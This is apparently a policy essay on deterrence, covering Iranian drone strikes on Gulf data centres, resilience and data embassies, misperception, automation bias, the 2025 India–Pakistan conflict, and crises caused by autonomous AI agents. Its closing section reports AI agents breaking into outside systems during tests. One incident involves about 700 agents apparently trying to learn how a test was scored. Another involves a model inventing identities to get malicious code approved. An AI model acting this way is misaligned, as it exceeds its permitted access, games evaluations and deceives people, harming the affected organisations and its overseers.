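Jarnecki and Sylvia think that Iran probably hit the UAE sites on purpose. They doubt that it knew whether any military work ran there, so it could not have been confident of disrupting any. The attack disrupted daily life and harmed countries that support the United States. It damaged the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, threatened American technology shares and used up scarce air defence missiles. In their view, this fitted Iran's aim of restoring deterrence by punishing its enemies.

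Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, replies that it did not work. The money for these projects comes largely from state funds that can wait decades for a return, and the Gulf still has cheap energy. It is also close to its customers. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. Soliman, writing in May, noted that the investment firm Brookfield had confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's state fund.

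RUSI's account describes what Iran wanted and also says that the reasons for building in the Gulf remain, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The main question is how many projects have gone ahead since.

Several companies are going ahead with plans in the Gulf despite the risk of war. Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026) reported that Microsoft had announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects move ahead despite the risks of war* (2026) reported that the Saudi state-backed company Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion and said its plans were on schedule. Work also continued on Stargate UAE, the first phase of a campus planned to use five gigawatts of power.

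Other signs are less encouraging. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of that campus, had still not signed a lease. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) found in October that almost all the region's planned data centres were still at the design stage. A company that announces ten billion dollars of investment by 2030 can also spend less without saying so.

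Iran has therefore made building there more expensive but has not driven the industry out. Analysts who spoke to The New Arab expected higher insurance costs and more backup sites inland or in Jordan. Continued investment does not settle whether the strikes restored deterrence, because Iran presumably cared more about stopping the American bombing than about Microsoft's building plans. The bombing stopped for a few weeks in the summer, but nobody has shown that damage to data centres contributed to the pause.

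### How many drones it takes

Soliman reports that by 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles, and that 253 of the drones and 150 of the missiles got through. The defenders had stopped about 95 per cent of the drones and 93 per cent of the missiles, and Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is quite feasible.

That depends on how many drones the attacker sends at each one. If every drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, whatever happens to the others, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is

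1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 14 drones, the chance of hitting a chosen building is about even, and with 45 it is 90 per cent. Iran launched more than 50 drones a day on average up to 6 May, so on an ordinary day it could have had a 90 per cent chance of hitting any one building if it had attacked nothing else.

If better defences stopped 99 per cent of drones, the attacker would need 69 drones for an even chance of getting at least one through, and 230 for a 90 per cent chance.

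The formula assumes that interceptions are independent, which is doubtful when drones arrive together, because defenders may run out of missiles. Suppose they stop 95 per cent of the first 20 drones but only 80 per cent of the next ten. The chance of at least one hit from 30 drones is then 96 per cent, compared with 79 per cent if they had kept stopping 95 per cent. But 95 per cent is an average over many targets, and a site with its own guns and jammers might do better. Not every hit disables a data centre, but the cooling equipment usually stands outside, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that knocking out some of the chillers could take a whole site offline.

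The UAE is acting on these risks. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials now expect to split most of the planned campus into a network of sites around the country, some underground. They are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains, and the new design includes interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended the opposite approach, deliberate vulnerability.

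Air defences are limited, so governments must also choose what to protect. Soliman contrasts giving data centres their own defences with relying on a national system that also covers cities and power stations. Guarding a few points is usually easier than guarding a country, but a missile battery beside a data centre may be too far away to protect the plant that supplies a city's drinking water.

### Spreading a service over several sites

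Suppose a payment service runs at three sites, any one of which can carry the whole service, and a single hit disables a site. An attacker who divides 45 drones equally among the sites has a 54 per cent chance of hitting each one but only about a 15 per cent chance of hitting all three. A 90 per cent chance of hitting all three would take 66 drones per site, or 198 in total, whereas 45 would be enough if the service ran at only one site.

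If the service needs two of the three sites, the same 45 drones have a much higher chance of stopping it, at 55 per cent. AWS was in roughly this position in the UAE.

Surviving the loss of a second site takes a lot of spare capacity. Three equal sites can lose one without dropping any work only if each normally runs at two-thirds of its capacity or less, and they can lose two only if each runs at a third or less. Few owners will leave two-thirds of their chips idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

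A government can reduce the cost by deciding in advance what to switch off. Hospital records must stay available, while training an AI model can usually be paused for a month. If essential services make up a third of the load, one of three sites can carry them all in an attack, and the other two can run at full capacity in peacetime. This works only if the operators have agreed to drop everything else and have practised doing so.

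Shared dependencies can undo much of this. If all three sites draw power from one substation and have no backup, the attacker can send all 45 drones at the substation and regain its 90 per cent chance. A fault in shared software may disable all three sites without any drones. Suppose each site has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing during an attack, so all three fail together once in a thousand attacks. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of a fault that takes down all three, the overall risk rises to about 2.1 per cent, roughly twenty times higher. Adding a fourth site would hardly reduce that risk.

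Cables matter in the same way, especially to customers who move their work overseas. Kahn reports that 17 undersea cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. The war and renewed threats from the Houthis in Yemen have put cables in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz at risk at the same time.

These weak points are hard to find. Jarnecki and Sylvia write that most governments do not know in detail which essential services depend on which cloud companies, or where the machines are. A bank and its backup supplier may rent computing in the same building without either knowing it.

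### Moving data abroad

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law a week before Russia invaded, and officials began copying registers and other records to commercial clouds elsewhere in Europe. Russia aimed an early cruise missile at a government data centre, but by then destroying one building would not have destroyed the state's records. Jarnecki and Sylvia note that Ukraine then expanded its digital public services under bombardment. Ukraine's Delta system, which helps commanders follow the battle, also runs in the public cloud.

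After cyberattacks disrupted its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, Estonia spread out its systems and began planning for how it might lose control of its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonians call it a data embassy because Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the Estonian part without permission. If an invader held Tallinn, an Estonian government in exile could still use these records to prove who owned property.

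The two arrangements have different weaknesses. Estonia has legal control over its servers, but they are in one place and have limited capacity. Ukraine gained far more capacity, spread across many places, but depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. A company can change its terms or lose interest, and after the Gulf strikes its data centres may become targets. The Strategist suggests that some systems essential to a nation's survival may need a backup that the government controls.

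AWS told customers to move their work out of the war zone, which favours foreign clouds. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, a specialist on Iran who spoke to The New Arab, thinks Gulf states may instead build closed civilian clouds, separate from American military networks, so that Iran has no reason to attack them. Her idea has some legal support, since a data centre can be a lawful target only if it also does military work. But an attacker cannot easily tell whose work a data centre is running, and Iran seems to have struck without knowing.

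Moving data abroad reduced what Russia could gain by attacking servers, but Russia went on to bomb Ukraine's power stations, which can't be backed up abroad. Making one part of a country more resilient may simply lead the attacker to target another. A clerk also needs electricity and an internet connection to read a register held abroad. Ukraine has relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, so it replaced some of its dependence on buildings at home with dependence on one foreign company.

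### People who can still decide

Wohlstetter listed making and communicating a decision among the hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. Britain addresses this by having each new prime minister write sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Once the letters are on board, the method needs no network, and an enemy cannot change the orders by killing the prime minister.

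Civilian services need similar arrangements. The small state should decide in advance who may move the central bank's records abroad, ration electricity or disconnect a ministry from the internet if the responsible minister cannot be reached. Naming three deputies helps little if they all rely on the same telephone network. Most of the equipment belongs to private companies, whose engineers may have to act within minutes, so they need written authority and another way to reach the government.

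Iran's enemies had killed some of its leaders by the time of the March strikes, and Jarnecki and Sylvia say a junior commander may have ordered the attack on the data centres. If so, delegation may have allowed Iran to retaliate despite the attacks on its leadership. But officers who can fire without orders may also keep firing after their leaders want to stop, which makes any promise of restraint less believable. It is therefore sensible to give many people the authority to keep services running, for example by switching on a generator, but very few the authority to attack another country.

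Armies should also rehearse without their software. Like Delta, the American military's Maven Smart System runs on a commercial cloud. A headquarters that has used AI for years to sort its reports may find that nobody remembers how to sort them by hand. The Strategist recommends regular cross-industry exercises, partly because adversaries notice them. An open exercise can show a rival that services will recover after an attack, though it may also reveal which ones take longest.

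### Trust and the will to resist

Backup systems won't help a state keep resisting if its people would rather surrender. In *National Will to Fight in Allied Democracies*, Wild and Fraser (2026) compared 37 countries, all NATO members or American allies in the Indo-Pacific, on conditions that might help the public endure a war. They could not measure will directly, so they used stand-ins such as trust in government, the quality of administration, education, cyber security and the size of the armed forces. They ranked the countries on each measure and averaged the ranks.

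| Country | Trust in government | Government effectiveness (World Bank score) | Average rank, as a place out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.5% | 1.22 | 1 |
| Finland | 80.7% | 1.74 | 2 |
| Estonia | 56.0% | 1.26 | 12 |
| Greece | 40.7% | 0.15 | 25 |
| Philippines | 82.9% | 0.15 | 26 |

Greece has more active soldiers per person than any other country in the study, but it ranks in the bottom half, partly because it scores poorly on trust and administration. The Philippines has one of the highest levels of trust but a weak administration, and Wild and Fraser conclude that trust does little without a government that can get things done. That is plausible, because people who trust that a water delivery is coming will queue patiently for it, but they will eventually stop if it never arrives.

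The ranking itself deserves less weight. It counts spending on space as much as trust in government, which helps put the United States first, and its figures on trust date from 2020. Wild and Fraser say they are not predicting how anyone would behave in a war, and they did not check their measures against past wars. Ukraine, which is not in their sample, would have been a difficult case for the ranking because Ukrainians had little trust in their government before the invasion, but trust rose steeply once they were under attack.

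A rival that relied on peacetime surveys could have made the same mistake as Russia. A population's will to resist deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and even the population may not know until the war starts. Reserve training, civil defence drills and stocked shelters give an attacker more visible evidence than an opinion poll does.

### Attacks that resilience does not prevent

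Critics can object that these measures limit damage but don't prevent attacks, and Estonia's experience supports that objection. In August 2022, after Estonia removed a Soviet tank monument, pro-Russian hackers launched the heaviest cyberattacks on the country since 2007. The defences worked, so most people noticed nothing. But they didn't deter the hackers from trying, presumably because the attacks took almost no money or effort.

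Resilience can even make a small attack more attractive. Suppose that disrupting the island's payments is worth 20 units to the neighbour, but the neighbour expects retaliation to do it 25 units of harm, so it doesn't attack. The island then installs good backups. A strike would now cause only a few hours of inconvenience, worth 8 units to the neighbour, but the islanders would be very unlikely to go to war over that, so the expected harm from retaliation falls to 5. The net value of attacking rises from −5 to 3.

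Something like this may have happened in April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, President Biden urged Israel to treat that as a victory, and Israel's response was small. Iran attacked again in October with about 180 ballistic missiles. Israel had killed several of Iran's allies in the meantime, so its mild response in April was at most part of the reason for the second attack.

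A state can still try to deter attacks by punishing the attempt instead of the damage. In the example, any penalty above 8 is enough, so the small state does not have to threaten war. It could freeze the neighbour's assets, expel its diplomats or disable the computers that launched the attack. It would have to show who was responsible for every attack and punish each one, because an unanswered attack suggests that the next will go unpunished too.

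Backups do not deter an attacker whose gains do not come from disruption. The Guards boasted in July of destroying a cloud region that was already offline, and every drone that Bahrain shot down in November still used up some of the country's defences. If Iran mainly wanted to show that it could reach American property, backup copies held by Amazon's customers in Frankfurt would not have prevented that. The Strategist accepts that resilience reinforces military deterrence but does not replace it.

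Resilience is useful even when it deters no one. It limits the harm from intrusions that no government intended, such as when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. It also gives leaders time. If payments still work and orders still get through, the small state can spend a day finding out whether the drones over its data centre came from the neighbour's government or from an officer acting alone, before it decides what to hit.

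## Reading a rival's signals correctly

A government that spends a day investigating who sent the drones may become more certain of whatever it already believed. Much of Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* explains how this happens to intelligent, well-informed leaders.

### How leaders misread one another

Jervis argued that people fit new information into what they already expect. He did not think this foolish, because most evidence about a foreign government is ambiguous, and an analyst with no expectations could not interpret it. The mistake is to use a belief to interpret a report and then count the report as further support for that belief.

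Suppose an analyst is 75 per cent sure that a neighbouring state is planning an attack, which is odds of three to one. She then receives five reports that are equally likely whether or not an attack is coming, so she should still be 75 per cent sure. If she mistakenly treats each report as 1.5 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't, her odds rise to 3 × 1.5⁵, or about 23 to one, and she becomes 96 per cent sure.

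Evidence that contradicts a leader's view of a rival has little effect if it arrives bit by bit, because the leader can explain away each piece on its own. This habit can make leaders too trusting. In June 1941 Stalin dismissed many warnings of a German invasion, partly because he expected Hitler to make demands first.

Leaders also tend to think a rival is more unified than it is. They know how often their own departments get in one another's way, but they see only the other government's actions and look for a plan behind them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy at first called it an escalation by the other side. The shootdown nearly set off American strikes on air defence sites in Cuba, as Lin-Greenberg recalls in *Wargame of Drones* (2022).

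Leaders who do not intend to attack usually assume that the rival knows this. If the rival then arms itself, they conclude that it must be planning aggression, since they believe it has nothing to fear from them. The rival may be reasoning about them in the same way.

### The alarms of 1983

In 1981 the KGB began Operation RYaN to look for signs that the Soviet Union was about to face a nuclear attack. It told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as lights on late in ministries and unusual appeals for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

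The satellite alarm that Petrov dismissed in late September 1983 began with one missile and grew to five. Petrov, too, fitted the evidence to an expectation, in his case the sound one that a real American first strike would involve far more missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rising missiles.

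Historians disagree about how close this false alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could also have doubted the alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that they would have wanted more than a satellite warning before retaliating.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff used new message formats to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and some prepared to load nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the alert level in response. According to the 1990 review that described the KGB's computer program, Washington might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger without realising it. The review described Perroots's decision as fortunate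 but ill-informed.

Historians disagree about what Soviet leaders believed. Nate Jones, who got many of the American documents declassified, thinks they really feared an attack. Simon Miles, using archives from the former Soviet bloc, argued in 2020 that Moscow knew it was watching an exercise and did not expect an attack. The alert does not settle the question, because generals may take precautions against something they think unlikely. President Reagan had been in office for almost three years before he considered that his peaceful aims might not be obvious to the Soviets. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that they were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody was planning one.

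Zatsepina (2026) points out in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that the known near misses are probably only a fraction of the total, because governments keep others secret. An AI system that learns from the public record will have the same gaps, and its users may not know what is missing.

### What AI changes at each stage

Suppose twenty ferries gather in the neighbour's northern port, and the small state wants to know why.

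AI can help to collect evidence by identifying what is missing from satellite images as well as what is present. It might show, for example, that ferries have gathered without fuel barges. But the neighbour can try to deceive it. Yuan (2026) reports in *China and AI-Military Integration* that there are Chinese concerns that an opponent could disguise its missile launchers. Wider surveillance also produces more false alarms. If software watches 1,000 independent indicators, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking alarming by coincidence on any day, at least one will do so on about 63 per cent of days.

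The analysts then need to filter what they have collected. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using the Maven system have done with 20 people the targeting work that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a filter that looks for signs of attack can repeat the mistake of Operation RYaN. Suppose the small state intercepts 1,000 messages, of which 200 sound threatening. If the filter passes on 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, the analysts see 180 threatening messages and 40 others. Threatening messages are then 82 per cent of what they read, although they were only 20 per cent of what was intercepted. Reading a random sample of the rejected messages would reveal the distortion.

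A language model can help interpret a rival's signals by translating quickly, finding every similar gathering of ferries in the past 20 years and suggesting explanations that analysts had not considered. Zatsepina cites proposals to use AI this way to understand a rival's motives and red lines. But the model may reflect its makers' assumptions about the rival. And if it summarises ten articles that all rely on one anonymous official, a hurried reader may think that ten independent sources agree.

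An AI adviser doesn't get tired, so it can remind officials at any hour that they can wait. Its advice can also make a weak case look strong, and a language model's recommendations can change when someone rewords the question. Zatsepina worries that officials under pressure will treat a machine's recommendation as authoritative, especially if it agrees with what they already think. Much depends on how officials use the time AI saves. If AI cuts the analysis from eight minutes to two in a ten-minute crisis, the leader has eight minutes to think instead of two, but that gain disappears if everyone decides to act six minutes sooner.

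### People who take advice from machines

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice when that advice deserves trust. Both have led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the computer.

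Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

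People who knew least about AI changed their answers after getting its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, since the AI may be right. A more telling result is that, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of good decisions about whether to switch rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased.

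The adviser's description also mattered: people followed the AI more often than the human when the adviser was described as still in training, but followed the human more often when it was described as fully trained.

For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for skill and other differences.

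This is encouraging, but training may not be the whole reason. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure may overstate aversion to AI. It seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch, so someone who was right from the start would count as having rejected correct advice. The study counts 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if all such trials were included, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

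Interpreting a rival's signals is harder than identifying an aircraft from its visible wings and tail. Real systems may also be right far more often than the advisers in these experiments, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate machines. An operator who has seen 500 correct warnings will find it hard to doubt the next one. *AI-nuclear integration* also reports automation bias in an experiment closer to Petrov's situation, in which participants faced a simulated crisis with an AI warning system.

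Experts may lean the other way when deciding whether to use force. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, found that American national security experts were less willing to take military action on intelligence analysed by AI than on intelligence analysed by people. That caution would have been useful in Petrov's case, where the warning was false, but it could be disastrous if the warning were real.

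### Attacks that involve no crew

The same experts thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI weapon accidentally killed American troops than when only human operators were involved. A government that blames a machine to calm the country it harmed may therefore make that country angrier.

Losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

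Lin-Greenberg tested this difference with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had half an hour to respond after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and none of them recommended air strikes. One of these teams agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams had lost an aircraft with a crew of four, and all three recommended air strikes.

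Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless, the chance that those same three lost a crewed aircraft was one in 35. A survey of 158 American officers gave the same result, even when the pilot survived.

The drones in these games had remote pilots and were the targets of attacks, so the games provide little evidence about how a government would respond to an autonomous weapon that killed its soldiers. Lin-Greenberg also found in another wargame that players may be more willing to shoot down drones because they expect a mild response. A crisis with many drones could therefore have more incidents, each less likely to lead to war.

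### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and proposed a neutral investigation. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. It called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and stressed that it had hit no military bases. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians, called them an act of war and claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft. At the end of May India admitted losing some aircraft but did not say how many.

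Pakistan probably did not misread India's strikes. India's director general of military operations later said that he had tried to explain them to his Pakistani counterpart and was told that a severe response was inevitable. Pakistan could understand that India meant the strikes to be limited and still refuse to accept attacks on its territory as a normal reply to terrorism.

Over the next two days the two countries fought the first large drone battle between nuclear powers. On 8 May Pakistan said it had brought down 25 Israeli-made Harop drones, which circle over an area and dive at a target. India said it had attacked air defence radars, including one at Lahore, and that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones to 36 places that night. Pakistan's defence minister denied that his country had attacked. Because drone raids put no pilots at risk, both governments could treat them as less serious than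 another air battle. But countries also look for enemy radars before a larger attack, and neither side could tell from the drones alone whether the other was planning one.

India launched the larger attack before dawn on 10 May, firing missiles at Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is near the capital and the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases, and its prime minister later said it had planned to attack that morning anyway. Its military announced a meeting of the body that oversees nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said no meeting was scheduled.

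#### What the public saw and what officials knew

Much of the public was following false reports of the war. On the night of 8 May, Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. In one widely shared video, which someone had made by altering real footage with AI, a Pakistani military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. Several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Official Pakistani accounts passed off a video-game clip as combat footage.

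There is no public evidence that any of this led either government to use force. Commanders had radar and their own officers' reports, and anyone in Karachi could see that the port was intact. The story of an attack on the port was not absurd, though, because the Indian navy later said it had been ready to strike Karachi. False news can also affect leaders who do not believe it. Viewers who thought India was about to win had reason to be angry about a ceasefire, and Indian nationalists abused the foreign secretary online after he announced one.

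A senior official repeated at least one fabrication. Days after the fighting, Pakistan's foreign minister told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the king of the skies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out that the Telegraph had not printed this.

The clearest sign of dangerous uncertainty among officials is Rana Sanaullah's account of a real missile flying towards Nur Khan. Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether it carried a nuclear warhead. He was a politician talking on television and may have exaggerated, but no one can trace a source or weigh explanations in that time.

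#### How the ceasefire came about

On 8 May Vice President JD Vance said the war was none of America's business. According to CNN, he called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, the next day after receiving alarming intelligence, whose content is still secret. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief. On 10 May, at 3.35 pm Indian time, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the fighting soon stopped.

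Pakistan thanked Trump for his mediation. India insists that the two armies settled the matter directly and rejects his claim that he used trade as a threat. The phone call and the American pressure both happened, but the public record does not show how much the pressure contributed to the call.

### When rivals mean different things by deterrence

India and Pakistan know each other's habits from repeated conflict, but larger nuclear powers may not even share a definition of deterrence. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Zatsepina explains that it covers active military and non-military measures before and during a war, whereas the Western idea centres on threatening a response. Under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia also aims to keep an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. An American official may mistake that uncertainty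 for confusion or recklessness when Moscow means it to deter.

Such a difference can make a program give the wrong answer even if all its data are correct. Suppose it starts with a 20 per cent chance that Russia wants a major war, and Russia then carries out one limited strike. The programmers assumed that a state would do this 80 per cent of the time if it wanted a major war and 5 per cent of the time if it was trying to avoid one. The program therefore raises its estimate to 80 per cent. If Russian planners who want to avoid a major war would actually order a limited strike as a warning 40 per cent of the time, the right answer is 33 per cent.

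Zatsepina argues that AI is therefore likely to amplify these misunderstandings. She draws on doctrine, speeches and earlier scholarship, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear command. The risk is plausible, but human analysts make the same mistake, and someone can at least find the 5 per cent in a program and change it, provided officials know the assumption is there. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision, as experts at Russia's defence ministry recommended in 2021, does not help if that person sees only the 80 per cent.

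The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers compellence, so a Chinese statement about deterring Taiwan may also mean forcing it to change course. Yuan finds that Chinese writers worry that AI-assisted American surveillance could locate the missiles and submarines China needs for retaliation. Americans may see the same sensors as early warning and assume that Beijing does too. Some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the United States attacked one of these to win a conventional battle, China might conclude that its nuclear forces were the target.

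According to Yuan, Chinese analysts have fairly little trust in AI for nuclear command. They fear errors that nobody can explain, corrupted data and rushed decisions, and they want people to stay in control. They also think nuclear powers can keep the overall balance stable by hiding, hardening and duplicating their forces. Yet the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and Yuan calls Beijing's position ambivalent. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries have less reason to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI if they are confident they could retaliate after an attack. If so, China's caution may depend on whether it still believes its missiles would survive an attack.

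### Checking a reading before acting on it

Analysts should do as much of this work as they can before a crisis. For the twenty ferries, they might list an invasion, an exercise, a bluff and a local commander acting alone. They then estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Here are two of the four, with invented figures:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it before an invasion | Chance of seeing it during an exercise |
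|---|---|---|
| Ferries put to sea at night | 90% | 90% |
| State television threatens the island | 80% | 60% |
| Coastal hospitals clear their beds | 70% | 10% |

The ferries are the most alarming sight, but they don't help analysts tell the two explanations apart because they would sail in either case. The empty beds are seven times as likely before an invasion as under the other explanation. If those were the only two explanations and the analysts began with a 10 per cent chance of invasion, the beds alone would raise it to 44 per cent.

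Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a well-known version of this method, but filling in a table does not guarantee a better answer. In a 2018 experiment by David Mandel and colleagues, intelligence analysts trained in Heuer's method were slightly less accurate than those who were not. Combining several analysts' estimates substantially improved accuracy.

Someone also has to find out where the hospital story came from. Suppose three news sites carry it, and such a report is four times as likely if an invasion is coming as if one isn't. Three independent reports would raise the chance of invasion from 10 per cent to 88 per cent. If all three sites copied one anonymous post, the chance would rise only to 31 per cent, and to less if the neighbour's intelligence service might have written the post. An analyst who asks an AI system for a summary should be able to open the original source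 of every claim in it.

Analysts judging whether a rival is about to invade should write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. They might agree to lower their estimate of the chance of invasion if the rival's ferries have taken on no fuel by Thursday, and to raise it if troops board them. Without a written record, an analyst who expects an invasion can decide on Thursday that the lack of refuelling is a trick.

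If half the team puts the chance of invasion at 10 per cent and the other half puts it at 70, their report should tell the president that they disagree and why, rather than just give the average of 40. One group may trust a report about coastal hospitals that the other doubts. Calling a doctor on the coast may then be more useful than adding another satellite.

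## Handling a crisis in which a machine may have acted on its own

One possible explanation for the twenty ferries was that a local commander acted alone. With AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves, it is also possible that nobody gave an order. A government that did give one could also use this possibility to deny it.

Suppose a company in the small state uses such agents to test the navy's defences against hackers. At 2 am one agent strays into the network that links the neighbour's coastal radars, and half the radars stop sending data. The company's engineers are asleep. The neighbour's duty officer knows that the small state has missiles on its cliffs, and that anyone planning to fire them would want to disable those radars first.

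In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides such a crisis into four phases. The initiation is its cause, either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a dangerous way. The action is what the system then does, the effect is the harm that follows, and the response is what the harmed state does about it. A response can start the cycle again, because the harmed state may use AI systems that also fail or provoke someone. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and security between American and Chinese experts.

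The two governments do not go through these phases in the same order. The neighbour sees the effect first and has to reason back to the cause. The small state is in a position to investigate the cause, but it may not yet know that anything has happened. They need each other's information:

| Question | Who can answer it | What the evidence might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Did the small state order it? | Its ministers, commanders and intelligence chiefs | How it approves secret operations |
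| Did the agent fail or exceed its instructions? | The company, from the agent's records | How the agent works and what the navy was testing |
| Did someone hijack the agent? | The company and the neighbour, by comparing records | Weak points on both sides |
| Has it stopped? | The company for its own machines, the neighbour for its network | How far into the network the agent got |
| What did it damage? | The neighbour | Which radars the neighbour relies on |

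Even finding out whether anyone ordered the action can take a government time. Its intelligence service may run operations that the foreign ministry doesn't know about, so a diplomat who assures a neighbouring state that nobody ordered the action may be sincere but wrong.

### How long it takes to find out

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

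Australia is an American ally, and the website held health service statistics. But a government that found a rival's AI agent in its radar network would have settled on an explanation in far less than three months.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. A foreign analyst who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders would probably not have guessed that motive. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had hacked outside organisations, and both paused some training while they strengthened their safeguards (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

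Agents can also leave misleading traces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If the agent in the radar network had done something similar, the neighbour's investigators might mistake its work for that of a team of human spies.

None of these agents is known to have entered a military network or made a government think it was under attack. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how long it takes to explain an incident than of how a rival would react to one.

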